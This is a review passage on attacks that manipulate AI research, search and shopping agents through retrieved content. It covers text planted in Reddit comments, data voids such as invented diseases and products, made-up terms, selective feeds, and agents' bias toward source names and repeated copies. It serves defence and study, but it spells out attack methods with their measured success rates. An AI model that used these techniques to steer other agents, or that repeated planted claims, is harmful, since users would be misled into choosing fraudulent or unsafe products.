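In the simulation, no report mentioned an invented product unless the altered text had reached the agent. The success rate is therefore a product of two factors:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

When the attacker altered one page, Co-STORM's exposure was 60.6% and its mention rate given exposure was 50.6%. Multiplying them gives about 30.7%, the share of all reports that mentioned the invented product. The table shows the same breakdown for each system when the attacker alters one page, three pages or every retrieved page from one forum community.

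| System | What the attacker alters | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | A community | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | A community | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
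| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | A community | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The study's best-known result, 38–51%, is the share of reports that mentioned the product when the agent had been exposed to the planted text, with one page altered, according to the results tables. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cite the planted text, which makes it easy to misread. Among all reports, 22–37% mentioned the product. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*, a news report on an earlier version of the study, correctly includes the exposure condition.

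Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page in every exposed run. It is less clear for mentions, because with one altered page, exposure was more likely than a mention after exposure in all three systems. In Co-STORM, exposing every run would raise the mention rate to 50.6%, while a text convincing enough to be mentioned in every exposed run would raise it to 60.6%.

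But the attacker can improve the second factor by writing more. In a separate test on Xfinity cancellations, Co-STORM mentioned the invented service in 15.4% of exposed runs when the text had about 8 words and in 100% when it had about 21. Better wording doesn't help in runs where the agent never retrieves the page.

A second experiment supports this more directly. After a draft of the study became public, moderators of medical supplement forums reported that they were already dealing with such attacks. The researchers then took 460 questions from posts about supplements, limited to compounds with little good evidence. They tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM was exposed to the attack content in only 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound. The rate among exposed runs was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test, so nearly all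 of the drop in the overall mention rate, from 30.7% to 10%, came from lower exposure. The supplement questions were more varied, which probably left fewer pages in common.

A report can mention the invented compound without recommending it. In one of the published examples, the report says only that some users had switched to it. That is still a serious error in a medical report, but it's milder than telling the reader to take the compound.

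### Differences between systems and topics

Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink use the same model and search engine, so their differences come mainly from how they handle what they retrieve. Co-STORM puts every snippet into its store of findings. STORM simulates several experts with different perspectives, who may or may not use a given snippet. OmniThink was the hardest to influence because it cuts pages into pieces and keeps only the three whose embeddings are closest to each section of the report.

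OmniThink's results also show that exposure isn't enough to get a product mentioned. When the attacker altered a whole community instead of one page, exposure rose from 57.4% to 86.4%, but the share of reports that mentioned the product fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0%.

Results varied even more by topic. Among runs exposed to the planted content, an invented alternative to the AAA, the American motoring club, appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a new roadside service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while models are less likely to accept an unknown currency. The attack failed on weight-loss supplements because no run in any system retrieved a targeted page.

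These topic figures are rough. Co-STORM's mention rate for the Xfinity cluster was 41% in the main test but 72% in the length test, though both used one altered page and about 13 words. High recurrence in one round of searches also evidently doesn't guarantee exposure in the next. In the vacuum-cleaner cluster, one video had come up for all 11 questions, but OmniThink had no exposed runs when the researchers tested the attack.

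Snippets are short, so 13 words can make up a third of one. To test whether planted text has less effect on a longer page, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The added text made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the agent retrieved. When the systems were exposed to it, the mention rates were 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the snippet test on three pages, which is the fair comparison, so dilution helps a little. Co-STORM's overall rate fell much further, from 40.9% to 18.8%, mostly because its exposure nearly halved.

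### Generative engine optimization

WARP relies on another page's place in the search results. A company that wants its own page in AI answers may instead try generative engine optimization (GEO), writing or altering content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend it. Aggarwal and colleagues formally set out the idea in 2024 and proposed changes such as adding statistics, quotations and references or adopting a more authoritative tone. The term now covers a broad range of practices. In a Chinese law article, *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) distinguishes work on source quality, coverage of rare queries, reputation control and intervention in the model itself.

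The evidence that honest rewriting works is weaker than the marketing suggests. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on more than 1,900 queries in six areas, from retail products to news. For each query, the model wrote an answer citing documents from a fixed set. The researchers rewrote a document and measured how many places it moved up in the order of citations. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and area gave a statistically significant gain, all of them in product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, there were no significant gains, and every method moved retail products down on average.

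Position in the context mattered far more than rewriting. The best rewriting method for retail products, adding a summary at the top of the page, moved a document up by an average of 0.36 places with GPT-4o-mini. Putting the document first in the context moved it up by 2.77 places. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more sellers used the same method, since one document can only move up if another moves down.

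The disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues comes partly from what each study counts. The older study mostly measured how many words of the answer dealt with a source. A page can get more words without being cited earlier, and Puerto and colleagues point out that the older study's own position-adjusted scores generally fell. More words might still be valuable to a seller.

C-SEO Bench doesn't settle the question, because it tests honest improvements but not manipulation, and it starts with documents already in the context. It therefore can't show whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved, and many retrievers do respond to style. Allouah and colleagues also found modest gains in their mock shop when they tailored a description to a particular shopping agent.

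The benchmark and WARP are more consistent with each other than their headlines suggest. If position counts for more than wording, an attacker would do better to find a prominent page that accepts comments than to polish an obscure one, and WARP takes this approach.

### Data voids

An attacker has no prominent page to outrank when the query is a data void, meaning that little reliable material exists for it. Whatever someone has published then dominates the results. Suppose an agent opens three search results at random. If the results contain ten accurate pages and one false page, the agent reads the false page 27% of the time. If the false page is the only result, the agent reads it every time and finds nothing to contradict it.

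A post on a little-visited personal website can be enough. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, told Scientific American in the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that people could change what AI tools tell others by posting on their own websites. He published an article on his personal site, which gets little traffic, that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write and cited a championship that never happened. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

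The choice of topic helped the trick work a lot. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* observes that Google's data on search interest in the subject is a flat line. Nobody else had ranked journalists in this way, so no other source contradicted Germain. One article about one silly subject can't establish how often the trick would work on questions people actually ask, but it does show that three widely used products had no effective check against a lone, unsupported source.

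Attackers can also create a void by inventing a name. On 15 March 2026 the 3·15 Gala, an annual consumer-rights programme on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reported on companies that sell GEO. According to GMT Eight's *In‑Depth Analysis Of The “GEO Chaos” Exposed On 315* (2026), in the broadcast's main example, fabricated promotion for a product called Apollo-9 led several AI systems to recommend it within days. Because the product did not exist, there were no test reports, customer complaints or rival descriptions for the systems to find.

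The Chinese case involved an existing business. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that providers charged a fee and promised clients a prominent place in AI answers, which made advertisements look like authoritative information. These sales claims may well be exaggerated. The Apollo-9 demonstration is better evidence, though it too comes from a television investigation rather than a controlled experiment. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reports that regulators and experts issued warnings after the broadcast.

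An invented product is useful mainly for fraud, since a real company has to sell something that exists, but an invented term can influence the choice between real products. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker makes up terms such as "blizyester" and plants web pages about them. If an agent comes across such a term while ranking options and looks it up, it finds only what the attacker has written. In the paper's experiments, models with a search tool did search for these terms, and the planted results could change their decisions.

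A careful agent should look up unfamiliar words and take account of what it finds. The paper calls the technique an "on-policy attack" because the agent behaves as its developers intended at each step and still produces the outcome the attacker wants. For example, if a dishonest seller tells the brewery's agent to avoid pumps with a certain made-up coating, the agent could search carefully for the coating and become more confident in a danger that doesn't exist.

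### Steering by selection alone

An attacker who controls which content an agent sees may not need the false claims or invented things described so far. Suppose a real pump has ten honest reviews, five good and five bad. In the model from the first section, let each good review have a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that the pump needs no service for five years, and each bad one a ratio of 1/3. An agent that starts at odds of 1/4 and reads all ten reviews stays at a probability of 0.20. If it sees only three of the good reviews, the odds rise to 1/4 × 3³ = 27/4, a probability of 0.87.

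None of the three reviews is false, but the agent is wrong to treat them as if they had reached it by chance. If somebody could have found three good reviews whether or not the claim was true, seeing them is hardly evidence for the claim, and the agent should keep its estimate near 0.20.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) measured how far selecting what a model reads can shift its decisions. From a pool of short, synthetic posts for and against remote work, each model read 45 that favoured the office or 45 that favoured working from home. It then made six decisions for a company, such as where to recruit. Each decision had three options, ordered from office work through a mixture to remote work. The study measured how many steps apart a model's choices were after the two selections.

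Seven families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, differed widely in how far the posts shifted their decisions. Across the six decisions, OLMo 3 shifted an average of 0.83 steps toward the posts' position, while LFM2.5 shifted 0.13. When the models received the posts as a fixed dossier instead of a social-media feed, the averages were 1.02 and 0.11. In a matched test on one susceptible model, choosing one-sided posts shifted its decisions, but reordering the same posts did not. Order can still affect other outcomes, such as the citation order that Puerto and colleagues measured.

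Usman also warned the models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might favour one side. Such a warning doesn't show a model what is missing, and it reduced the effect by only 0.025 steps on average, statistically indistinguishable from no reduction.

Usman also tested stronger systems, three tiers of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on the same decisions. After correction for multiple tests, the full 45 posts had no significant effect in any of the 18 combinations of tier and decision. The largest effect was 0.40 steps, on how to judge employees' performance. Usman doesn't take this as proof of robustness, and the test can't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. But the results do rule out any simple claim that controlling an agent's feed is enough to control its decisions.

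The posts were also opinions about one subject, so they only weakly resemble true but selected facts. A model can't check a statement that offices help people work together. Models might resist empty opinions more than a list of real product tests with the bad results left out, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found a more general effect. Eight models chose between more and less cautious actions after reading material that leaned one way. They chose the less cautious action 0.5% to 39.8% of the time after negative material and 58.9% to 82.7% of the time after positive material, so the majority choice reversed in every model. Comparing two extremes makes the effect look as large as possible. Compared with its baseline without such material, Mistral Small 3.2 moved 24 percentage points in the positive direction, but its 5-point move in the negative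 direction could be chance.

Usman's study suggests that a small test can show which decisions are vulnerable. A test with only five posts on each side predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 sizeable effects in three model families that Usman had held back to check the predictions. Developers could run such a test before they release an agent, but an attacker could also run it to learn where a biased selection would be worth the effort.

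Controlling which content an agent sees normally takes more access than posting a comment. A shop can choose which reviews its visitors see, and a social network can choose what its feed contains. A pump maker can't do either, but it can come close by paying people to vote for favourable reviews or by republishing those reviews in many places. It is uncertain how much more persuasive a message becomes when it comes from many accounts. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared messages from one source with messages from several, showing them to agents the same number of times, and found that using several sources did not reliably change the agents' positions more. If that holds more widely, a network of fake accounts helps an attacker mainly by getting the message seen more often.

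## Which sources does an agent believe?

When texts in its context conflict, an agent often has little basis for choosing between them except who wrote them. Source authority is the weight an agent gives a claim because of who appears to have made it. The brewery's agent can't take a pump apart or wait two years to see whether the seals fail, so it has to rely on what others say, as people do for most of what they know about medicine or distant countries.

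Deferring to a source with a good record is rational because the record is evidence of how likely the source is to be right. Suppose a testing institute gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is true, and the users of a forum get 60% right. In the odds model from the first section, an answer from the institute has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one from a forum user has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the institute confirms that the pump runs for five years without a service and a forum user denies it, an agent that starts at even odds should move to odds of 9/1.5 = 6, a probability of 0.86. An agent that ignored their records and treated the two alike would stay at 0.50.

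An agent judges a source's reliability only from cues such as a name, a web address or a title. Deferring to such cues becomes a weakness when they are easier to acquire than reliability itself, because unreliable sources will then acquire them too. For example, an unreliable seller can also write a good product description.

Deference to a source also becomes a weakness when it outweighs better direct evidence. An agent can use a shop's record to judge what to expect of a product it can't inspect. But if the listing shows that a pump lacks a feature a brewery needs, the shop's record doesn't make the pump suitable. The agent should then use the record only to judge what the listing leaves open, such as whether its figures are honestly reported.

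### Relevance before credibility

Older evidence suggested that models gave credibility too little weight. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs arguing for each answer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Newer models have long since replaced the five they tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2.

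The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, made little difference or made a paragraph less successful, compared with adding a thank-you to the reader at the end. Adding an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question made a paragraph much more successful.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and ignore features that people find important. Only part of this looks like a failure. References that a language model has just added to a text are no evidence for the text's claim, so models had no reason to choose the edited paragraph more often. Their response to the opening sentence is harder to excuse, because both paragraphs already addressed the question.

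Three studies from 2026 find that models respond strongly to sources. This can be consistent with the findings of Wan and colleagues, who left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge a paragraph only by its wording. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, point out that the older study examined what evidence convinces models but not whose evidence does. The newer studies vary the name attached to a claim or compare items from different named sites. A model could ignore an added footnote and still prefer a government registry to an anonymous user. The newer studies don't settle whether current models have also become more responsive to references and tone.

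### A shared order of preference

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, scientific journals and online shops. The researchers first asked each model directly which of two sources was better. Then they attached the names to two versions of the same content, such as two news stories with the same meaning, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. They controlled for order, so a consistent choice showed a preference for the name.

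Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones. Where models had strong preferences, they ranked the sources in similar ways, so an attacker's text under a favoured name should work on many agents. When asked directly which sources they trusted, models often gave answers that didn't match their choices between stories, so asking is a poor way to learn their preferences. Most of the models were small, and the set included GPT-4.1 Mini but no current flagships.

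The preferences also changed with the subject. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and 19% for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Rational deference should vary this way, since a good record in medicine is weak evidence about image recognition.

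Other results are harder to defend. Models weighted a source's age differently depending on whether the text gave its founding year or its age in years. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given its handle on X.

Schuster and colleagues invented their sources because, with real names, it is difficult to separate a model's trust in newspapers generally from its trust in one newspaper. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and were attributed to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social-media users.

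For each of 7,440 conflicts, the researchers measured how the sources changed the probability of an answer A:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

A model might see two tables that give different dates of birth for the same person. If it gives one date a probability of 0.50 when the tables have no sources, and 0.62 when that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a private person, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

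All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven preferred institutions (governments and newspapers) to individuals (people and social-media users), and the combined ranking had the same order, with governments ahead of newspapers. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had weak effects. Adding "Can't be answered" as an option hardly changed the order of preference, and most models rarely chose it.

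An invented agency has no track record, so the models were applying a presumption about agencies in general. This is a reasonable starting point, but Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking as a standard. They note that interest groups can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account.

### One witness counted twice

The ranking did not hold when a claim appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues tested one table from a government agency against three versions of a conflicting claim from social media. The last column shows how much each version shifted the models' preferences, compared with a single table from one user.

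| How the social-media claim appears | Is there a second witness? | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | Yes | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | Yes | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | No | 30.0 points |

When the social-media claim appeared in two tables from two users, every model preferred it to the government's. When both users were named above a single table, the models preferred the government's version, even though the information was the same. Repeating one user's table also made every model prefer that user's claim, although it added no information. The models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared. This fits the experiment with agents' feeds in the previous section, where adding sources made no reliable difference if the number of showings stayed the same.

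In the odds model, this is the error of counting copies as independent evidence, and it can lead an agent to reject a better source. Suppose the two claims start at even odds, the user's post multiplies the odds of the user's claim by 3, and the agency's table multiplies them by 1/5. The odds are then 3/5, a probability of 0.38, and the agent should side with the agency. If it counts a copy of the post as a second independent source, the odds become 3 × 3 × 1/5 = 9/5, a probability of 0.64, and it sides with the user.

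The mistake is the second 3. Given that the original post exists, the ratio for the copy is

P(copy appears, if the claim is true) / P(copy appears, if the claim is false)

Someone who copies posts without checking them is equally likely to repeat a claim whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the copy should not change the agent's confidence in the claim. Many real cases fall between copying and independent reporting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a second user just repeats the first and a 20% chance that they report their own experience. That experience would support the claim 75% of the time if the claim were true and 25% of the time if it were false. The second user's agreement then has a ratio of (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75)/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12.

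Counting copies as witnesses removes most of the protection that a good authority provides. If an agent gives each copy a ratio of r and the opposing authority has a ratio of G, then n copies win as soon as rⁿ is greater than G, or

n > ln G / ln r

With r = 3, an attacker needs two posts to defeat an authority with a ratio of 5, and only five to defeat one twenty times stronger, with a ratio of 100.

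Repetition may sway models less in real use than it did in these tests. The tests used identical tables and required answers without step-by-step reasoning, and the models are now at least a generation old. Even so, this weakness matters more than most because an attacker can exploit it by posting the same thing twice, without having to pass for a trusted source such as a government agency.

### When the name beats the better item

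A preference between two matching tables may not matter much in practice, where an agent finds its own options and they differ in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested this situation with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers. For each one, the agent wrote a query, received up to ten live web results, each with a title, snippet and address, and selected the ones worth showing to the user. It couldn't open the pages.

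A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, with the sources hidden. Song and colleagues then compared results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites. They rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position.

From these comparisons, they estimated a rating β for each site, with 0 for the average site, and turned it into a preference score:

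τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

Here ν reflects how often an agent selects both results or neither. A score of +10 means that the agent selects a site's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average site. The table gives the range across the 12 models for some of the most frequent sites.

| Site | Request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
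| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| Springer | Papers | +6 | +25 |
| GitHub Pages | Papers | +8 | +17 |
| Reddit | Papers | −38 | −21 |

The models again agreed on most sites. Facebook and Reddit did badly, much as invented social-media users did in the synthetic experiment. Models favour GitHub Pages, perhaps because researchers use it for pages about their papers. But anyone with an account can publish there for free, so the address is easy to obtain and doesn't guarantee that a page is reliable.

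These scores reflect how suitable a source is as well as trust in its name. A Facebook page can mention all the right features and still be a poor answer for somebody who wants to book a room. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues showed agents pairs of equally suitable results and swapped the web addresses, leaving the titles and text unchanged. For products, agents chose the preferred address 19 to 65 percentage points more often than the other, depending on the model. The gap was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, though three of the 12 hotel results could have been chance.

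Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met every requirement that the other met and one more, counting only the comparisons in which the agent selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. They chose it 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the better item came from the preferred site and the worse one from the dispreferred site.

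The 68% figure covers only comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items, so it is not an error rate for whole searches. It also comes from the original search results, so it reflects every difference between the sites' pages, whereas the test that swapped addresses used only equally suitable items. No experiment in the study shows that the name alone makes agents choose the worse item two-thirds of the time.

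The harm from a site preference also depends on how often the worse item is on the preferred site. In GPT-5.6 Luna's product searches, this happened in 644 comparisons, while the better item was on the preferred site in 7,313. The model chose the worse item in 92% of the first group and almost none of the second, for an overall error rate of about 8%, compared with 18% for pairs of neutral sites. The corresponding rates were 22% and 20% for papers, and 16% and 14% for hotels. The preference therefore didn't greatly raise this model's overall error rate, and in shopping the rate was lower. But the preference concentrated the errors on users whose best option was on a site the model didn't prefer, and an attacker can choose to list a bad product on a preferred site.

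### Two proposed origins

Song and colleagues propose that a model may learn during training to use the source as a shortcut. If the better of two products usually comes from the same shop, a model can do well by recognising the shop's name and hardly reading the listings. Their search data fits this idea. Among the 20 most frequent sites for each model, those whose results met a larger share of the requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers.

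To test whether such training could create a preference, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names. The better response always selected the product that met more requirements. A particular shop had the better product in 80%, 50% or 20% of pairs, depending on the version of the training data.

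When the models then chose between equally suitable products, those trained on the 80% version picked the favoured shop 70–75% of the time, compared with 49–51% for the balanced version and 25–29% for the 20% version. A model can thus acquire a preference for a name from training that rewards only suitability. This doesn't establish that existing preferences arose the same way, since the experiment doesn't show what the developers' training data contained.

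Khan and colleagues found that models built on the same Llama 3.1 base but trained differently afterwards had markedly different source preferences, so later training can change them. They also checked ten collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had many such mentions but ranked low with the models, while the BBC and CNN had few and ranked high, so these mentions don't explain the preferences.

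Song and colleagues also propose that, during use, an agent may fill gaps in a listing with its preconceptions about the shop, for example when a request sets a price limit and the listing gives no price. They noticed agents justifying a choice by saying that a shop usually has low prices. To test this, they gave five models pairs of equally suitable products, one from a preferred shop and one from a dispreferred shop, and then added the same acceptable price to both. They also tried two instructions in the system prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop.

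| Model | No intervention | Same price added to both | Told that shop and price are unrelated | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

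Adding the price weakened the preference in every model, so missing information explains part of the preference, but how much varies by model. An agent with no preference would choose the preferred shop half the time. Adding the price removed about 75% of Tulu's excess over 50% (28.3 of 37.6 points) but only 6% of Qwen3.5's (2.8 of 46.4 points), so something other than the missing price must account for nearly all of Qwen3.5's preference.

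### Attempts to weaken the preference

Telling a model to ignore the source is the simplest remedy, but it mostly failed. Telling models that shop and price are unrelated changed the results by little more than a point. Khan and colleagues had models choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of the same events, collected by the news aggregator AllSides. Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect, and in some cases it strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist material.

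Instructions that gave the model something definite to act on worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first in choosing between Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Telling a model that the shop it is biased against is usually cheap also worked, but this replaces one preconception with another that may be false, and the developer has to know about the bias in advance. Where possible, it would be better for the agent to look up the missing price. The agents in Song and colleagues' experiments couldn't open the listings to do this, but many real agents can.

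Training can weaken a preference as well as create one. Before direct preference optimization (DPO), three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54–63% of pairs of equally suitable products. After DPO on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50–52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it in 18–25%, so careless rebalancing would create a bias against Amazon.

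Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the effect of repetition while keeping the order of preference. A prompt that asked models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to match the answers that its own unmodified version gave when nothing was repeated. The training minimised

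loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, new with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition in conflicts between government agencies and unattributed claims from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The preference for the agencies fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the lesson carried over to types of source that the model hadn't met in training.

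The researchers tested the method only on this model and on tables with identical contents, where a program could simply have deleted the duplicates. On the web, copies often differ in wording, and independent sources can produce similar texts. If two technicians each report that a pump's seals failed after two years, a model trained to disregard repetition might count their reports as one.

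## How can a source's authority be faked?

An attacker can imitate in text most of the signs an agent uses to judge a source. This is usually much easier than breaking into a hospital's records or a newspaper's website. The table sorts these signs by what the attacker forges, with examples from the brewery's search for a pump.

| What the attacker forges | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | A page attributes its review to a testing institute that had no part in it |
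| Form | An advertisement looks like a laboratory report |
| Channel | A claim arrives as the output of a price-comparison tool or as a message from another agent |
| Tone | A text states a guess as a plain fact |
| Corroboration | Several pages cite one another, or cite tests that never took place |

A single forgery often fakes several signs of authority at once. A fake journal article has an invented author, the format of a study and a list of references, so the fact that an agent believed it doesn't by itself show which of these persuaded the agent.

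The easiest way to fake authority is to use a false name. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, models preferred government agencies that didn't exist, which suggests that a name can help an attacker just by sounding official. On the web, however, the search tool normally shows the agent a page's real address, so an agent that compared the address with the name on the page could catch many false names.

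### Clinical notes and Reddit posts

In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues of how language models handle false medical claims. The press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* from Mount Sinai, which led the study, describes three kinds of test material: real hospital discharge notes, each with one invented recommendation added; common health myths collected from Reddit; and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. The researchers asked the models to identify incorrect medical information, so the task itself implied that the material might contain errors.

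Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. The press release says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but Dennstädt and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both give 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries.

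Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the claims differed. The Reddit myths have circulated for years, so the models' training data probably included refutations of them. The claims in the notes were new and often mild, such as advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, and each one appeared among genuine recommendations. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the physicians' scenarios, so medical writing alone doesn't seem to be enough to make them accept a claim. A better test would put the same false sentence in a hospital note and in a Reddit post.

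Another part of the study kept the claims the same and changed only how the prompt introduced them. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt said that a senior clinician with long experience had confirmed them. When it said that many people supported them, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points. Telling a model that a claim is popular may therefore make it less likely to accept the claim, even though actual repetition made acceptance more likely in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues. The clinician's endorsement made no material difference to acceptance of the Reddit myths. Because the endorsement came from the prompt, a retrieved page that claims to speak for a senior clinician might carry less weight.

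GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some models, including the small Gemma 3 4B, accepted more than 60%. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, forged an identity, a form and some corroboration when she invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screen light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she made up a university and a researcher because universities rank highly as sources, and that she spread the name across several places to make it seem credible.

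Her team put out two blog posts and two preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, citing a report in *Nature*, says that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition.

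The preprints resemble research only superficially. The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial of 50 participants in which one group spent twelve hours a day in blue light for four weeks.

The abstract gives the blue light's wavelengths as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range for green to red light. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the papers thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers states outright that it is entirely made up.

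The dates make this case weaker evidence than it appears that an academic format helps false information influence AI systems. The preprint about the trial went online on 6 May 2024, so it can't have influenced Copilot's answer in April. The other preprint had appeared only on 26 April, so the blog posts, the earliest from mid-March, are the likelier source. An answer within weeks of those posts also suggests live web search, although Osmanovic Thunström had set out to show how false information passes through training data. No other source mentioned bixonimania, and in such a data void, a couple of plain blog posts may have been enough to shape the answer.

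Osmanovic Thunström says that when someone described the symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before bixonimania. Some of the other answers came from asking about bixonimania by name.

Later, a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The fake now had corroboration from real researchers, who had evidently not read the preprint carefully. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, but she gives no before-and-after measurements. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, and on 10 April the preprint server withdrew the trial paper by three invented researchers, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024).

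### False results from a trusted tool

Agents have good reason to trust their tools, since a search or a database query often corrects the model's mistakes. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls what the tools return. Their attacker can't see or change the model's weights, system prompt or internal state. The agent can look for contradictions but has no independent way to check the results.

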